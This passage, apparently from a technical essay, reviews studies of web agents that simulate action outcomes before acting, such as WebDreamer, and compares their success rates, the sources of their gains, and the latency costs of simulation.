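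The table gives success rates with and without simulation. The first three rows are from OSUNLP and Orby AI's *Dreamer 7B*, a summary by WebDreamer's developers. The next two are from *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), in which Shen, Hu and colleagues rebuilt WebDreamer with a different language model. The last is from *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), which used its own simulator.

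| Test | Language model | Reactive | With simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-4o | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Mind2Web-live | GPT-4o | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 12.7% | 14.7% |
| WebArena-Lite | GPT-4o | 13.9% | 28.5% |

WebDreamer's large gains did not reappear when Shen and colleagues tested it. They found no gain on VisualWebArena and a gain of two percentage points on Online-Mind2Web, or six of its 300 tasks on live websites. Six tasks is not much evidence, because the language model that graded them agreed with human graders only 85 percent of the time. But the result depends on the model. With GLM-4.5v, simulation raised the success rate on 56 tasks involving classified advertisements from 21.4 to 33.9 percent.

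Shen and colleagues also changed the method so that a judge can reject every candidate action, explain why, and have the agent propose new ones. WebDreamer has to carry out one of its candidates even if all of them look bad. The revised agent completed 24.5 percent of tasks on VisualWebArena, only about four tasks more than the reactive agent, and 16.0 percent on Online-Mind2Web. Still, being able to reject every candidate makes sense for irreversible actions, where doing nothing may be the best choice. The tests measured only task completion, so they don't show whether the judge prevented harmful actions.

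Even a large gain may not come from prediction, because an agent that simulates also considers several actions before choosing one, which could help by itself. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* separates the two effects. The reactive agent completed 13.9 percent of WebArena-Lite tasks. When GPT-4o proposed five actions and picked the best without any simulation, the figure rose to 21.8 percent. When it also received a prediction of each action's result, the figure rose to 28.5 percent. So a little over half of the gain came from having alternatives, and the rest from predicting their effects.

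The same paper offers a reason why predictions sometimes fail to help. A simulator may describe the next page well but miss the difference between one action and another. The researchers tested this by giving a judge a predicted description and two real pages, and asking which page the action had produced. Guessing would be right half the time. With descriptions by GPT-4o, the judge picked the right page 49.4 percent of the time. A small model trained to reproduce the structure of the next page scored 47.8 percent, probably because most of a page stays the same whatever the agent clicks. The researchers then trained the same small model by rewarding it whenever the judge picked the right page, and it reached 80.8 percent. That model supplied the predictions in the last row of the table.

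Given GPT-4o's score, some of WebDreamer's original gain may have come from choosing between several actions and depended little on the quality of its predictions. The two papers used different tasks, so this is only a suspicion.

Accurate predictions are not enough either if the agent decides for itself how to use them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models an exact simulator, a copy of the environment where they could try actions without consequences. The tasks were two puzzle games, navigation through a simulated home and moving objects with a robot arm. Average success fell for six of the models, stayed the same for one, and rose slightly for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in almost every task, and its success rate dropped from 35 to 27 percent. Instructing the models to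 simulate every action made the results even worse. The models often planned repeatedly without making progress or misread the simulation results. In WebDreamer, by contrast, ordinary code determines when to simulate and compares the results, which leaves less room for such mistakes.

Simulation also takes time. WebDreamer needs at least three rounds of model calls before each action, to propose actions, simulate their results and score them. If each round took 10 seconds, the agent would act on a page it had last seen 30 seconds earlier. If important changes came once a minute on average, as in the earlier example, the chance of a change before the agent acted would be about 39 percent, up from about 15 percent with a single round. An agent that simulates therefore has more reason to check the page again just before it clicks.

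Builders can avoid some of this delay by doing the predictive work in advance. *ActionEngine* (2026) explores a website before receiving any tasks and stores a map of its pages and the actions that lead from one to another, much as Toto did with its landmarks. Like an index of code, the map can go out of date. *DynaWeb* (2026) uses a simulator of websites to train an agent, which then responds to each page without looking ahead. This agent had a higher average success rate than one that consulted a simulator before acting, both on copies of websites and on live ones. By the reasoning of Richens and colleagues, though, the better the agent gets at long and varied tasks, the more of the simulator's knowledge it must contain.

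All but one of the success rates above are below 35 percent, and most come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models complete far more of these kinds of tasks without a separate simulator, and some may already compare the likely results of several actions in their own reasoning before acting. The tests therefore show that a simulator can help a weak agent, but not how much it would help a strong one.
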